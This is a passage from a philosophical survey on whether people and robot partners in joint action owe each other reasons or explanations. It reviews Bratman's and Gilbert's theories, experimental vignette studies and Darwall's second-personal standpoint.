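Nyholm and Miller had more limited machines in mind than those of 2026. Nyholm writes that an automated car can't discuss the reasons for and against what it does, and Miller describes robots that follow precise rules in narrow domains. People can now ask a language model why it suggested a route, object to the answer, and get either a new route or a defence of the old one. A robot that interpreted instructions with such a model wouldn't need the ten-metre rule. If the person said she was making way for a wheelchair, it could drop the question. If she said she wanted to pass a friend's desk,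 it could remind her that the manager wants to save charge.

Nyholm's reason for excluding machines from the agents who owe each other justifications is the most open to challenge here. He requires an agent to be able to understand criticism and to defend or change its conduct in response, which is close to what Löhr asks of a cooperob. Nyholm could reply that producing suitable answers isn't the same as understanding criticism. He also expects responsible agents to be able to stand their ground, and a model that gives way whenever the user insists doesn't do that.

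Miller's claim about narrow rules now looks out of date for robots of this kind, though not for most factory arms. He confined his claims to existing robots and their near successors, and said that nobody could yet confirm or refute predictions about later ones. But better performance doesn't answer another part of his argument. Following Kant, he distinguishes complying with a moral rule from complying with it *because* it is a moral rule, and he thinks the second requires caring. A model may produce sensible statements about fairness without caring whether anyone is treated fairly.

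That reply creates a problem. If no behaviour could be evidence that a machine cares, then better robots will never change Miller's conclusion, and it is unclear why he limits it to present ones. If some behaviour could be evidence, he needs to say what it would be. He also describes robots as "constitutively unable" to perform morally significant joint actions, which is hard to reconcile with his caution about the future. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this problem because they grant robots all the relevant capacities from the start. But their conclusion concerns responsibility, and Beth still seems to have claims on her colleagues.

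*Engineering responsibility* (2022) considers what would follow if human practices partly determine who counts as responsible. If robots became fitting participants in exchanges of blame and justification, their makers might in effect have engineered responsibility, and the paper argues that people should prepare for this if such advances are likely. A similar argument might apply to claims. But a defender of the instrument view will ask what makes a participant fitting, since people swear at printers without making them answerable. Löhr would say a robot qualifies if it can assess what people say to it and set its own terms. Miller would say it also has to care.

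## Views that give robots a limited part in joint action

Löhr's cooperob is owed reasons, while the robots Miller describes are owed nothing. Other writers think many robots fit neither description, because they do more than a tool but less than a colleague. These writers treat such robots as limited participants in joint action. The question is then whether someone carrying a table with such a robot owes it a reason for "turn left", and whether it owes her reasons for what it does.

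### Good at means, silent about ends

Strasser and Wilby defend a middle category against two arguments. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that nobody can have an intention in isolation. To intend to pour coffee, a person has to believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and much else, so a creature without a network of such beliefs can't act intentionally at all. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals join in shared activities without the full network, and that an all-or-nothing line would imply that children become agents all at once. Searle thought that mental states are biological, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby answer that living bodies may be only one way of producing agency.

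These replies remove obstacles, but they don't show that any machine is an agent. An infant who joins in a game has wants and feelings, and a critic can say that these make up for her missing concepts.

Strasser and Wilby propose that some artificial systems have *minimal agency*, because they learn from experience, act with some autonomy and respond to social cues. In a *minimal joint action*, the machine meets different and less demanding conditions than the human.

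One account of the machine's part starts from Dennett's stances, which are ways of explaining and predicting what something does. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that a thing has a certain design and predicts that it will behave as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* appeals to beliefs and desires, and says that a chess computer moved its queen because it wanted to avoid losing the piece.

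Strasser and Wilby think the design stance and the intentional stance both mislead people about a robot partner. People who take the design stance overlook how rationally the robot acts within its own domain, where it chooses a route based on its destination and any obstacles. People who take the intentional stance attribute too much to the robot. That stance doesn't apply outside the domain the robot was built for, and people who take it are tempted to see the robot as a full, morally responsible agent, although it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down in the middle of a job.

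They recommend an "AI-stance" instead, which treats the machine as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends. It can work out how to reach a goal, but it can't evaluate or reconsider the goal, which comes from its designer or user. (Dennett himself applied the intentional stance to chess computers without making them moral agents, so his defenders could say that he needs a warning about its limits and not a new stance.)

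Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that this creates a difficulty. According to Bratman, people collaborate only if each intends the end, so a cook forced at gunpoint to help make a hollandaise sauce isn't collaborating. It isn't clear that any existing machine intends an end. Strasser and Wilby quote Dennett's remark that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would "cease to be merely a tool and become a colleague" if it could take full part in the human practice of giving and evaluating reasons.

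In the corridor, a robot of this kind could use the answer "because the room is on that side" and point out that the left-hand route takes more charge. But if the person said she cared more about seeing a friend than saving charge, the robot would have no view on whether she should. Means and ends are hard to separate, though, since a robot with a language model could discuss whether "save charge" rules out the wheelchair detour. Strasser and Wilby could reply that a robot can discuss ends without having any.

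Their account gives no basis for a duty to give the robot reasons. It comes closer to supporting a duty for the robot to give people reasons, because they think the AI-stance would let people assign a machine some moral responsibility within a limited domain. A robot responsible for its choice of route would presumably have to answer for it. How it could do so is unclear, and they suggest only that future research might consider giving such systems liability insurance.

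### Four ways of working with a machine

Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, classify interactions between people and machines by whether the two share a goal and whether people have fully described and anticipated the machine's goals and tasks. They give "collaboration" and "cooperation" special meanings.

| Type | Do they share a goal? | Did people anticipate everything the machine might do? | Example |
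|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Wholly or partly | A malware scanner that pauses when the user needs the computer's full capacity |
| Collaboration | Yes, one the human sets | Yes | A robot that assists with healthcare |
| Cooperation | Yes, one the human sets | No | An imagined rover that learns about an unknown planet |
| Social partnership | Not what decides it | Not what decides it | Two people working together |

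They call coordination partnership only in a trivial sense, and collaboration and cooperation weak forms of it.

Their rover, Co-OP, is a good test because it objects to an instruction. It runs on solar power, yet it takes a winding route through the shadow of a mountain. When the scientists on Earth try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that their route isn't optimal. They let it carry on, and months later they discover that energy fields on the sunlit ground would have drained it. Co-OP was right, but it gave no reason for its warning. Schmidt and Loidolt describe its part in the discovery as "blind" because only the scientists could make sense of what it had found.

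On one view, a social partner must be something that others can treat as an end in itself and not merely as a means, which requires consciousness. A person's attitude can't give a robot this status, so someone who feels that a robot is her partner may be mistaken. On this view, partnership also involves expectations whose disappointment counts as betrayal, and a robot that isn't a social partner can't be betrayed.

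Their view supports neither duty for today's robots. Even in cooperation, they say, machines remain "fundamentally tools". They want people to judge a robot's reliability by measurable criteria instead of trusting it as they would a person of good will. A rover that could explain why it avoided the sun would be easier to judge, which gives engineers a reason to build one but doesn't establish either duty.

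Progressing through the four types also doesn't bring a robot closer to having standing. A robot moves from collaboration to cooperation by learning to do things that nobody foresaw, but being unpredictable doesn't increase what people owe it, just as people owe the weather nothing for being unpredictable.

Schmidt and Loidolt are less consistent about commitments. They first say that collaboration with machines lacks joint commitments, and that a machine without experience would only mimic one. Later they say that collaboration makes joint commitments necessary, and that models a computer can process can help to establish them. Perhaps they mean two things by "commitment", an inner affirmation that robots lack and a record of who has agreed to what. A robot could keep such a record, and it is the only one of the two that roboticists can work with.

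### What commitments are for

Fernandez Castro and colleagues sketched a museum guide that shows how much such a record might do. They use it to combine two approaches to commitment.

The *functional approach* of John Michael and Elisabeth Pacherie holds that commitments reduce uncertainty. A visitor may not know whether the guide is ready to take him to an exhibit (motivational uncertainty) or which of them will set the pace (instrumental uncertainty). Even if they agree, each may be unaware that the other knows it (uncertainty about common ground). The proposed robot guide would address these doubts before and during the tour. It might ask "Are you in a rush? We can go faster if you want", and later move back and forth to show that it was still matching his speed.

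On this approach, an answer to "why left?" is worth giving when it removes an uncertainty that gets in the way of the work. Often a partner only needs to know what will happen next. Belhassein, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing joint action challenges in HRI*, review ways for robots to convey this without words. They describe an experiment by Anca Dragan and colleagues in which people worked more fluently with a robot when its movements were planned to reveal its intentions than when they were merely functional. Other robots project arrows to show where they are about to go. An arrow on the corridor floor would show the person that the robot was turning left, but not why. The functional approach therefore recommends that both the person and the robot give explanations where they help, but does not make this a duty for either.

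The *normative approach* holds that commitments create obligations to one's partners, who are entitled to demand compliance. If someone doesn't do as expected, a partner may blame them or ask for a justification. This supports duties between the person and the robot in both directions, provided they really are committed to each other. But, as on Gilbert's account, the duty to justify oneself arises only when something seems to have gone wrong, so the approach covers the energy case but not the missing-reason case.

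Fernandez Castro and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary, and for an engineer they probably are, since people who expect to have to justify themselves are easier to predict. But the approaches differ philosophically once one asks whether the obligation is real. The guide's check on a visitor who has stopped following is meant partly to make him aware of "his obligations to the robot". If he has wandered off to look at a space suit and owes the guide nothing, the check gives him a false impression, even if it gets him moving again.

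The proposed program would represent the human partner's obligation as an expectation, "human follows", together with signals and a set of reactions for when he doesn't. A car's seat-belt alarm works in a similar but simpler way, and nobody has an obligation to the car to wear a seat belt.

### Recognising a partner

Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, try to derive normative expectations from something simpler than a commitment. Philosophers often use "recognition" in a demanding sense. For Robert Brandom, recognising someone means taking her to have commitments and entitlements and to be capable of responsibility and authority. Others can then challenge her authority by asking for reasons. Brinck and Balkenius think this is far more than people can expect of robots, and they offer a "deflationary" version.

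In Brinck and Balkenius's account of mutual recognition, the robot identifies the person as someone it can interact with and confirms this, perhaps with a greeting or a slight change in how it moves. A merely scripted greeting doesn't count. Recognition becomes mutual when the robot and the person each show that the other can influence what they do, and taking turns sustains it. Brinck and Balkenius knew of no robot that fully met their requirements, though they thought all the necessary behaviour was feasible.

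Two carriers who recognise each other in this way are "functionally equal", meaning equal only for this task in this setting. Brinck and Balkenius expect this recognition to lead the person to adjust her movements to make the robot's next movement easier, and to treat the robot as worth listening to, rather than just watching what it does and working around it as she would with a tool.

That gives her reason to look at the robot before swinging the table left, and she might seem rude if she didn't. But she can look up, wait for the robot to shift its grip, and turn without ever saying why. Brinck and Balkenius set aside the part of recognition that involves asking for reasons, and they still describe robots as means to an end. Their view supports neither duty. The moral demands in their paper concern robots' users, whom designers shouldn't lure into emotional attachments a robot can't return.

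### Norms that depend on the role

The views so far concern what the machine can do, but people also expect different things from the same machine in different jobs. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life. That reply would look like a fault in a mental health app but might be appropriate from a maths tutor.

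Earp and colleagues' model distinguishes four functions that a relationship can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Each kind of relationship requires some of these and rules out others. For example, a boss may give orders to an employee, but not vice versa. The researchers expect people to carry some of these norms over to AI systems in similar roles, but are unsure which ones.

Applied to explanations, the model suggests that a robot tutor should give reasons, since a pupil who only hears the answers learns little. But Earp and colleagues say that good subordinates carry out reasonable and ethical instructions without complaint or needless delay, so a robot assistant told to turn left should normally turn. Human subordinates are also expected to question or refuse unethical orders. Earp and colleagues doubt that current AI systems can exercise the moral judgement this requires,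 but they think designers should make them refuse some orders.

People in charge have responsibilities too. In one example, a good theatre director gives an actor room to improvise and uses his helpful suggestions. A director might also explain her decisions to help the actor work better. With a robot, she would have that reason only if explaining improved its work, and even then it wouldn't follow that she owed it an explanation.

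The model describes which norms people hold, not whether those norms are correct. Earp and colleagues add that an approach like Darwall's, based on rights and duties that participants acknowledge to one another, may not suit current AI systems. They assume that these systems have no welfare to protect and can only simulate recognising such rights and duties. Their view therefore supports expecting a robot to give reasons when its role calls for them, but it doesn't support a duty to give the robot reasons.

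If the robot can't recognise duties, somebody else must be responsible for meeting the expectation. Earp and colleagues point out that a company usually provides an AI system and shapes what it does. They compare this with parents who hire a nanny and set limits on how she looks after their child. But the nanny can take on duties of her own and may come to care about the child. When a robot tutor refuses to explain an answer, the pupil's complaint seems to be against the company that supplied the robot.

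### Owing explanations without being owed any

Some of these views suggest that robots must explain themselves but can't expect explanations in return. This asymmetry is coherent. A witness in court, for example, has to answer a lawyer's questions even though the lawyer needn't tell her why he is asking them.

Whether a robot could be like the witness depends on what it takes to have duties and claims. Suppose that claims protect interests, while having a duty requires only the ability to understand a demand and meet it. A capable robot with no interests could then owe the person an account of its route without being owed an account of hers.

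On Gilbert's theory, the same result is much harder to reach, because a single joint commitment binds both parties to each other. The carriers could agree that only the robot has to explain its turns. But if the person then walked off and left the robot holding the table, the robot would still have standing to complain.

If robots can't have duties, then saying that a robot owes its human partner an explanation is shorthand for saying that the robot's makers or owner owe the partner something.

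If a robot has to account for its actions, its partner also has a reason to explain her instructions to it. Suppose the building manager asks the robot in the evening why its battery is so low. If the robot knows only that its partner said "turn left", it can't tell him whether the detour was justified. She may therefore have a duty to give the robot her reason, but she would owe that duty to the manager, not the robot.

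### Whether standing can be partial

A robot's abilities can come in degrees without its standing to demand reasons doing so. In Hohfeld's terms, a person either has a duty to the robot to answer or doesn't, even if the robot has only minimal agency. The duty can vary in how much it covers. A club treasurer, for example, has full standing to demand receipts from members who spend the club's money, but none to demand them from members who spend their own.

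A robot's standing could be limited in the same way. Someone who accepted the AI-stance might say that the robot can demand to know whether left is the quicker way, but not whether speed is worth the charge. This would be a real normative position if the person wronged the robot by refusing to answer. Strasser and Wilby's account of how machines reason doesn't show that refusing would wrong the robot, so the argument for that has to come from somewhere else, such as a joint commitment or Löhr's claim about how words like "owes" work.

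One way to test whether a robot has real standing to demand reasons, or only something that resembles it, is to imagine a case where no one else has a complaint. Suppose the robot asks "why left?" and the person ignores it. The table arrives undamaged, the manager doesn't mind about the charge, and the robot works just as well the next day. If anyone still has a complaint, it must be the robot. Of the views in this section, only the normative approach to commitment would imply that the robot has one, and that approach assumes that the person and the robot were committed to each other.

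## Whether acting together creates obligations

Philosophers disagree about whether two people who carry a table together are committed to each other just because they are doing it together. Gilbert and Roth think they are. Bratman agrees that partners often owe each other things, but he thinks the obligation usually comes from something else between them, such as a promise. If he is right, a robot could take a full part in the carrying and still have no claim on its partner.

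### Bratman's planning account

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, begins with one person's plans. Suppose a woman plans to visit her sister in Boston next month. She hasn't worked out how to get from the airport to the house, but she trusts herself to do so in time. Meanwhile, the plan means that she needs a plane ticket, and it rules out other options, such as a trip to Paris in the same week. Plans have these effects because planners are under rational pressure to find means to what they intend, to keep their plans consistent, and not to reopen a decision without new information. If she intends to go to Boston but never books a ticket, she is irrational by the standards of her own plan.

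Bratman then tries to build joint action almost entirely out of such plans. On his account, two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together. ("Together" has a thin sense here that also covers strangers on the same plane, so the definition isn't circular.)
2. Each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention. Their intentions then "interlock". Someone who plans to get his companion to Boston in the boot of a car fails this condition.
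3. Each intends that they get there by sub-plans that mesh and by responding to each other along the way. If one plans to go by train and the other by plane, their sub-plans don't mesh.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. Each can find out that all this is so.

When both people plan rationally, these conditions normally lead them to cooperate. Suppose one traveller can't manage his luggage. His companion intends that *they* get to Boston, and they won't unless she helps him, so she is under the same kind of rational pressure to help as to buy her own ticket. If she leaves him struggling, she is irrational, other things being equal, but nothing so far implies that she has wronged him.

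The fourth condition, that each traveller's intention depends on the other's, can involve obligation. The intentions may be linked because the trip would be no fun alone, because neither could board the plane without help, or because the travellers have promised each other to go. Only the promise creates an obligation. Bratman also describes a string quartet in which the cellist follows the viola because she intends that they play the piece by fitting their parts together. Her intention and skill explain what she does, whether or not she owes the violist anything. The quartet could play the same way if all four members were admirers of Ayn Rand who insisted that there are no obligations.

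Anyone who thinks that sharing an intention always creates obligations has to name the norm that creates them and defend it in awkward cases, such as when two people walk together for a few moments, when they torture someone together, or when one partner joined in under threat. Bratman concludes that obligations between partners are common but separable from the joint action itself. Many of them come from assurances or from deliberately getting someone to rely on you, and there are also general moral pressures to be helpful and courteous.

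Suppose that before lifting the table, the person assures her partner, "I'll tell you if I change the route". A human partner then has grounds for complaint if she doesn't. If she gives no such assurance, her partner can still point out that a detour makes no sense given their shared goal, but so could a passer-by who knew the plan, since anyone can notice that somebody is being irrational.

### Partners built to order

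Bratman's theory suits a method called creature construction, which goes back to Paul Grice. The philosopher imagines building an agent in stages and checks at each stage what it can do. The agent first only pursues goals, then gains the ability to plan, and then forms plans with social content. Bratman grants that some creatures might plan well and still be unable to act together, but he argues that adding his conditions to their planning is enough for joint action, without anything else that individual planners lack.

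Gilbert replies to this method with a story about Dee, who wants to buy creatures to carry her table. Dee worries that one of Bratman's creatures will change its mind and leave. Her worry raises a dilemma about the fourth condition. Either the creatures have a new sort of intention that they can't drop at will, in which case Bratman has added an ingredient after all, or the joint activity is unstable. Gilbert's own design adds joint commitment to remove the instability.

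The objection is weaker than it seems, because people also abandon joint projects, and a theory of how they act together should allow for that. Gilbert's creatures can leave too, though they violate a commitment when they do. Bratman can add promises to his design if the buyer wants more reliability. He can't guarantee that a creature does wrong by leaving when it has given no promise or similar assurance, but he doesn't think a theory of joint action should guarantee that.

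In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman argues that Gilbert builds our rough understanding of what partners normally owe each other into our rough understanding of what acting together is. He uses Gilbert's own example of Marta and José, who agree to walk to the bank while each secretly intends to give up on the way. Gilbert says they still have a collective goal. Bratman answers that neither of them intends that they reach the bank, so they share no intention to go there, and what each does intend would explain the walk breaking down. They may still owe each other something because they agreed to go, but that obligation would need the support of a norm about agreements, and it would not give them a shared intention to reach the bank.

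This reply is convincing if a theory of joint action has to explain how people coordinate. It is less convincing if the theory has to capture what people mean by "we're going to the bank", because Marta and José would both say that and expect to be held to it. *Joint Action*, a lecture on the dispute, addresses whether the link between shared intention and commitments to one's partner is intrinsic or extrinsic. Bratman's conditions don't produce such commitments, but this shows at most that his account is incomplete, and only if an account of joint action has to explain where the commitments come from. According to the lecture, nobody has established that it does.

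The two designs have almost opposite consequences for a robot. Bratman says that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same functions as the states he describes, and that much of the content of those states may be implicit, in dispositions to track what a partner is doing. He isn't discussing machines, but this makes it easier to imagine a robot that meets his conditions. Köhler argued that a self-driving car and its passenger need no shared intention. A robot would come much closer to sharing an intention with a person if it kept the goal of getting the table to its room *with* her, fitted its route to hers and helped when she lost her grip.

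But a robot that qualified in this way would gain little. When it asks "why left?", the person has a reason to answer if the answer will help them move the table, and she is irrational if she refuses for no reason. In the energy case, the robot can object that a longer route conflicts with their plan to save charge. But she would owe the robot an answer only if some moral principle required one and protected robots.

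If the person assures the robot that she will take the short route, and it sets off without recharging, she has certainly led it to rely on her. If she then takes the long route and leaves it stranded, whether she has wronged it under the principle about reliance depends on why that principle exists. If the reason is that being let down is bad for whoever is let down, the robot needs interests before it can be wronged. The robot may be covered, though, if the reason is that agents can't plan around one another unless assurances hold. Bratman's account leaves open which reason is right.

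Under Gilbert's design, a robot that takes part in a joint task would also have standing, so anyone who had it as a partner would owe it something. But the robot and the person would have to meet the harder test of entering a joint commitment.

### What people judge that partners owe each other

Bratman and Gilbert both rely on examples, but they judge the same ones differently. In one of Gilbert's examples, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, but Ned privately decides to stop halfway. When a friend asks how far they are going, Olive says that their intention is to reach the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, while Bratman thinks it stopped being true when Ned changed his mind.

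Several philosophers and psychologists have since asked people with no stake in the theories about such cases. All the experiments in this part used short written stories (vignettes) with only human characters.

Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2019), in *Normativity in joint action*, ran six studies with 153, 152, 160, 171, 161 and 101 American adults recruited online. Each participant read one version of a story and answered on scales from 0 to 6.

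In the first study, Will's car has broken down. Alexander either walks past, pushes the car for a few seconds, or says "Here, let me help" and pushes for many minutes. In both helping versions, he then leaves without a word. The researchers asked participants whether Alexander should tell Will that he is going. The median answer was 0 when he walked past, 4 after the brief help and 3.5 after the long help. Participants did not think Alexander was more obliged to help Will in one version than in another. So the duty to give notice seemed to come from having joined in, not from a general duty to help stranded motorists.

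The results for rebukes were weaker. In the second study, the researchers asked how acceptable it would be for Will to call out "Hey, where are you going?" The three versions did not differ significantly overall, although participants found the remark more acceptable after Alexander had helped briefly (a median of 3) than when he had only passed by (a median of 1). Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggest that Will may have standing to complain but no justification for doing so, since Alexander was doing him a favour. Gilbert herself draws this distinction, and it may be right, but it also protects her theory from an unwelcome result.

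The third study used a case with no favour involved, which Bratman had given as an example of joint action without obligations. Two people meet on Fifth Avenue in New York, walk and chat for six blocks, and then one leaves. Participants gave the person who stayed more of a right to call out than when the two had merely walked side by side, but the medians were only 1 for the brief, chatting walk and 0 for the parallel one. In the fourth study, participants judged whether the person leaving should say so, and the difference was much larger.

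The fifth study reversed the question, and it suggests that people infer a joint action from signs that someone feels entitled to hurry someone else along. Two men step out of a lift, and in some versions the one in front glances back so that the other speeds up, or tells him "Come on, hurry up!" Participants judged the men to be acting together more in these versions than when one simply followed the other out.

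In the sixth study, two men are breaking into a cash machine when one of them walks out. The median rating of his duty to tell the other was 5, compared with 0 for two strangers grabbing notes from a machine that had malfunctioned. This seems to count against the idea that such duties are ordinary moral ones, but the robbers were both acting together and behaving worse than the strangers, so the study can't fully separate the two influences. In *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship* (2024), Gomez-Lavin and Rachar ran two further studies and again found that people attribute obligations to partners in immoral actions. Friendship made the characters seem to be acting together more, but it didn't change what participants thought the characters owed each other.

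### Giving notice or asking permission

Gilbert claims much more than a duty to give notice, since on her account partners need each other's agreement to leave. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, tested this by asking 214 American adults whether the person who leaves has to seek permission. They used the Fifth Avenue story and added a version in which the two walkers promise to walk together. The median answers were 0 for the parallel walk, 0 for the brief chat, 1 for the livelier walk and 3 after a promise.

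Gomez-Lavin and Rachar then gave the brief-chat story to 192 more people. The median rating was 5 for a duty to give notice and 1 for a duty to seek permission. People who answered the permission question first rated the walkers as less together, with a median of 2 instead of 4. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that acting together brings a duty to give notice, while the duty to ask permission comes from promising.

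The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Ratings for the promise were significantly higher than for the brief chat, but the difference between the promise and the livelier walk was not quite significant. Even after a promise, the median rating was 3 out of 6, so people were lukewarm about asking permission.

In *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, Löhr (2022) objects that the researchers worded their questions differently, asking whether the walker *should* give notice but whether he *has to* seek permission. People readily agree that they should go to the gym more often without thinking that they have to. Löhr adds that Bratman could explain the duty to give notice as mere politeness. Participants might also miss a weak duty to ask when the other person is bound to agree. For example, a pupil has to ask before going to the toilet, even though the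 teacher would need a very good reason to refuse.

Löhr also doubts that a duty to give notice is a substantial obligation. If José can end his obligation to Marta whenever he likes by announcing that he is leaving, she seems to have lost the right she was supposed to have against him.

In their response, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar ask 101 more people the permission question, replacing "have to" with "should", and stand by their conclusion. They point out that a teacher wouldn't be satisfied if a pupil walked out and said "I thought you'd agree, so I didn't ask". People can therefore distinguish whether they have a duty to ask from whether the answer is certain. They also think a duty to spare a partner serious loss could be real even if a timely warning was enough to meet it.

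They seem right about this last point, since a tenant who has to give a month's notice owes the landlord something even though the landlord can't make her stay. But Löhr's remark about politeness is harder to dismiss when the partner is a robot. If people give notice out of courtesy, it is unclear whether they must do the same for a machine, and being impolite doesn't necessarily wrong anyone.

### When both partners have secretly given up

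Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested Gilbert's view more directly by keeping close to her examples and wording. They preregistered three experiments and recruited participants online without restricting them to one country.

In the first experiment, 92 people each read one of three stories. In one, Ned and Olive were hiking to the top of a hill together. In another, they had agreed to do so, but each had secretly decided to stop halfway. In the third, Olive had merely come across Ned on the path. In every story, Olive told a friend, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Participants rated on five-point scales whether her statement was accurate, whether the pair had a commitment to reach the top, and whether they had an obligation to do so.

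| Story | Mean rating: statement accurate | Mean rating: commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Hiking together | 4.56 | 4.08 |
| Both have secretly given up | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| Separate hikers | 2.86 | 2.89 |

The second row resembles the third. On Gilbert's view it should resemble the first, because the secret change of mind shouldn't matter. In a second experiment with 91 people, Olive instead said "We will walk to the top of the hill", and the pattern was much the same.

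A third experiment, with 63 people, used a story about two tennis players who had each silently decided to stop after the second set. Participants accepted the statement "We are playing a 5-set match" about as readily as when both players meant to finish (3.47 and 3.88, not a significant difference). This fits Gilbert's view, though the statement may sound true simply because the match is under way. Participants again saw less commitment when the players had decided to stop (2.83, compared with 3.70).

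These results fit Bratman's verdict on Marta and José better than Gilbert's. They also give Gilbert some support, because in the two hiking experiments people who saw more commitment also tended to find Olive's statement more accurate. Michael and Butterfill caution that both partners had given up in their stories, so Gilbert could be wrong about that case and still be right that one partner can't cancel a shared intention alone.

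Most surprisingly, judgements about obligation didn't differ significantly between the stories in any of the three experiments. Participants apparently thought that Ned and Olive, hiking together, had no more of an obligation to reach the top than two people who happened to be on the same path. Michael and Butterfill suspect that "obligation" sounded too heavy for a casual outing.

Another explanation is that they asked about a different obligation. They asked whether the hikers had to reach the top, while Gomez-Lavin and Rachar asked whether someone who leaves has to say so. One can consistently think that partners may quit but shouldn't leave without saying so. On Gilbert's account, partners owe each other more than that. Bratman could accept a duty to give notice if it comes from courtesy or from the expectations partners have encouraged in each other. Michael and Butterfill note that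 the earlier experiments can't rule out this explanation, because their design doesn't distinguish a duty that belongs to joint action from one that tends to come with it.

### Feeling committed to a robot

People's answers to questions about obligation may not match what they feel while working with someone. This matters more with robots, because a person might deny outright that she owes a machine anything and still feel uncomfortable about leaving it in the lurch. Michael and Salice think this is likely, and they distinguish four forms that a sense of commitment could take between a person and a robot:

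- The person feels committed to the robot.
- The person expects the robot to do its part.
- The robot is motivated to do its part because it registers that the person expects this.
- The robot expects the person to do her part.

The first form comes closest to a feeling of owing the robot something. Michael and Salice imagine a patient who takes her pills regularly because she made a commitment to her robot nurse. They think the fourth form could strengthen the first, because a robot that expects a contribution can prompt the person for it. A robot that stopped, turned towards its partner and asked "why left?" a second time might well make her feel she ought to answer.

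Much of the cited evidence comes from studies of people interacting with other people. In one experiment, four-year-olds could pull a small lever alone to get modest stickers or try a large lever to get much better ones, but the large lever moved only if another player also chose it. They were far more likely to try for the better stickers after making eye contact with the other player. Michael and colleagues compared two ways for a pair of people to clear a pile of sand. The pair either formed a chain, with one filling buckets and the other emptying them, or worked alongside each other. The chain generated a greater sense of commitment.

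These effects may not carry over to robots. When Vignolo and colleagues varied how closely a robot coordinated with its human partner, they found no main effect on the person's sense of commitment. Michael and Salice mention an experiment in which people responded with sympathy to images of a toy-like dinosaur robot being tortured, but people can feel sympathy for something without feeling committed to it.

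In a talk at the 2020 Collective Intentionality Conference, Michael described studies of ways to increase people's sense of commitment to robots. He hoped this would keep people alert when a robot works so smoothly that the task becomes boring, and make them willing to put effort into teaching a robot. An experimenter can observe both behaviours without asking anyone about obligations. But they are hard to interpret, since people may also keep teaching a robot because they are curious or because the experimenter is watching.

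### From what people think to what they owe

Survey results can't establish that an obligation exists, but they can count for or against a theory of obligation. Gilbert's theory is more vulnerable to them than most. As Michael and Butterfill point out, she holds that people who share an intention understand that having obligations to each other is part of what sharing an intention is. If ordinary partners don't understand this, her theory is wrong as stated, though she could drop that claim and keep the rest. She could also argue that people grasp the connection without being able to report it, in which case their behaviour would be better evidence than their survey ratings.

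On Bratman's view, facts about what people expect can help show that a real obligation exists if they are combined with a moral principle. Suppose almost everyone who hears "let's carry this" expects a warning before the other person lets go. A carrier who says those words then knows she is leading her partner to count on a warning. If it is wrong to encourage someone to rely on you and then let them down, she owes the warning.

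The same argument works for a robot partner only if the robot relies on her in a way that matters morally. Her feelings of loyalty are not evidence that it does.

Löhr suggests asking whether someone who leaves a joint action wrongs the other participants and owes them an apology. A vignette study could at least test whether people extend these judgements to robots. Researchers could replace the partner with a robot, vary whether it had agreed terms with the person beforehand, and ask the same questions about its owner. If respondents thought the person owed the owner an apology, they would be judging as the instrument view recommends.

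Such a study would also need to ask participants whether partners owe each other reasons. The experiments on Will, Ned and the walkers concern leaving, and the duty with the most support is to say that one is going. In the corridor, the person who says "turn left" has already told the robot what she is about to do. Someone who thinks partners must give notice could therefore think she has met her obligation without giving a reason, even when the left-hand route uses more charge.

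## What a partner must be able to do, and who is owed the answer

Partners may owe each other things because of a joint commitment, a promise or a moral principle about reliance. But people can owe a robot something only if it has certain abilities, and philosophers disagree about which ones. Even if a robot has them, the person who tells it to turn left might owe the explanation to someone else, such as the company that owns the robot.

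### Demands and the ability to answer them

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of giving someone who is standing on your foot a reason to move. You could get him to see that you are in pain, which a whimper might do as well as a sentence. Or you could demand that he get off. To accept the demand as valid, he must accept that you have the authority to make it and that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays. Darwall calls the reason given by the demand second-personal, because it depends on one person being in a position to address it to another.

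Darwall also imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on people's feet but denies that anyone has the authority to demand this of him. A person who always explains her instructions to robots because she thinks it is good practice could likewise deny that anyone, including the robots, has the authority to demand explanations from her.

Darwall holds that a conclusion containing ideas like authority and accountability can't be established from premises that leave them out. This supports the objection to Löhr that saying we owe robots reasons can be useful without being true. Löhr could answer that he is explaining what "owes" means, not justifying any particular demand.

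To hold someone responsible for meeting a demand, you also have to think that she can recognise the authority behind it and hold herself to the demand. Darwall calls this ability *second-personal competence*. Advice doesn't require it. You can advise someone to take her medicine without thinking that she could ever see why it is good for her, because she can simply trust you.

Darwall's example is a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. The private can't give her orders. But if she is giving him an order, and not just threatening him with detention, she assumes that he can accept her authority and see for himself that he would be to blame for disobeying. Darwall concludes that even an order between people of unequal rank presupposes a more basic authority that both share.

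If "turn left" is an order in this sense, the person giving it presupposes that the robot is competent. Darwall thinks competence is enough to give someone the authority to make demands, so anyone who sincerely gives a robot an order is committed to treating it as having the authority to make demands of her, though presupposing that the robot is competent doesn't make it so. She can avoid this commitment by regarding her words as a way of operating the robot, as Miller does.

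A competent robot still couldn't demand a reason for every instruction. Darwall thinks the sergeant must be able to justify her authority to the private in a way that respects his own authority, but he doesn't say that she must explain why she wants push-ups. In the missing-reason case, a robot that had agreed to let its partner call the turns might be in much the same position as the private.

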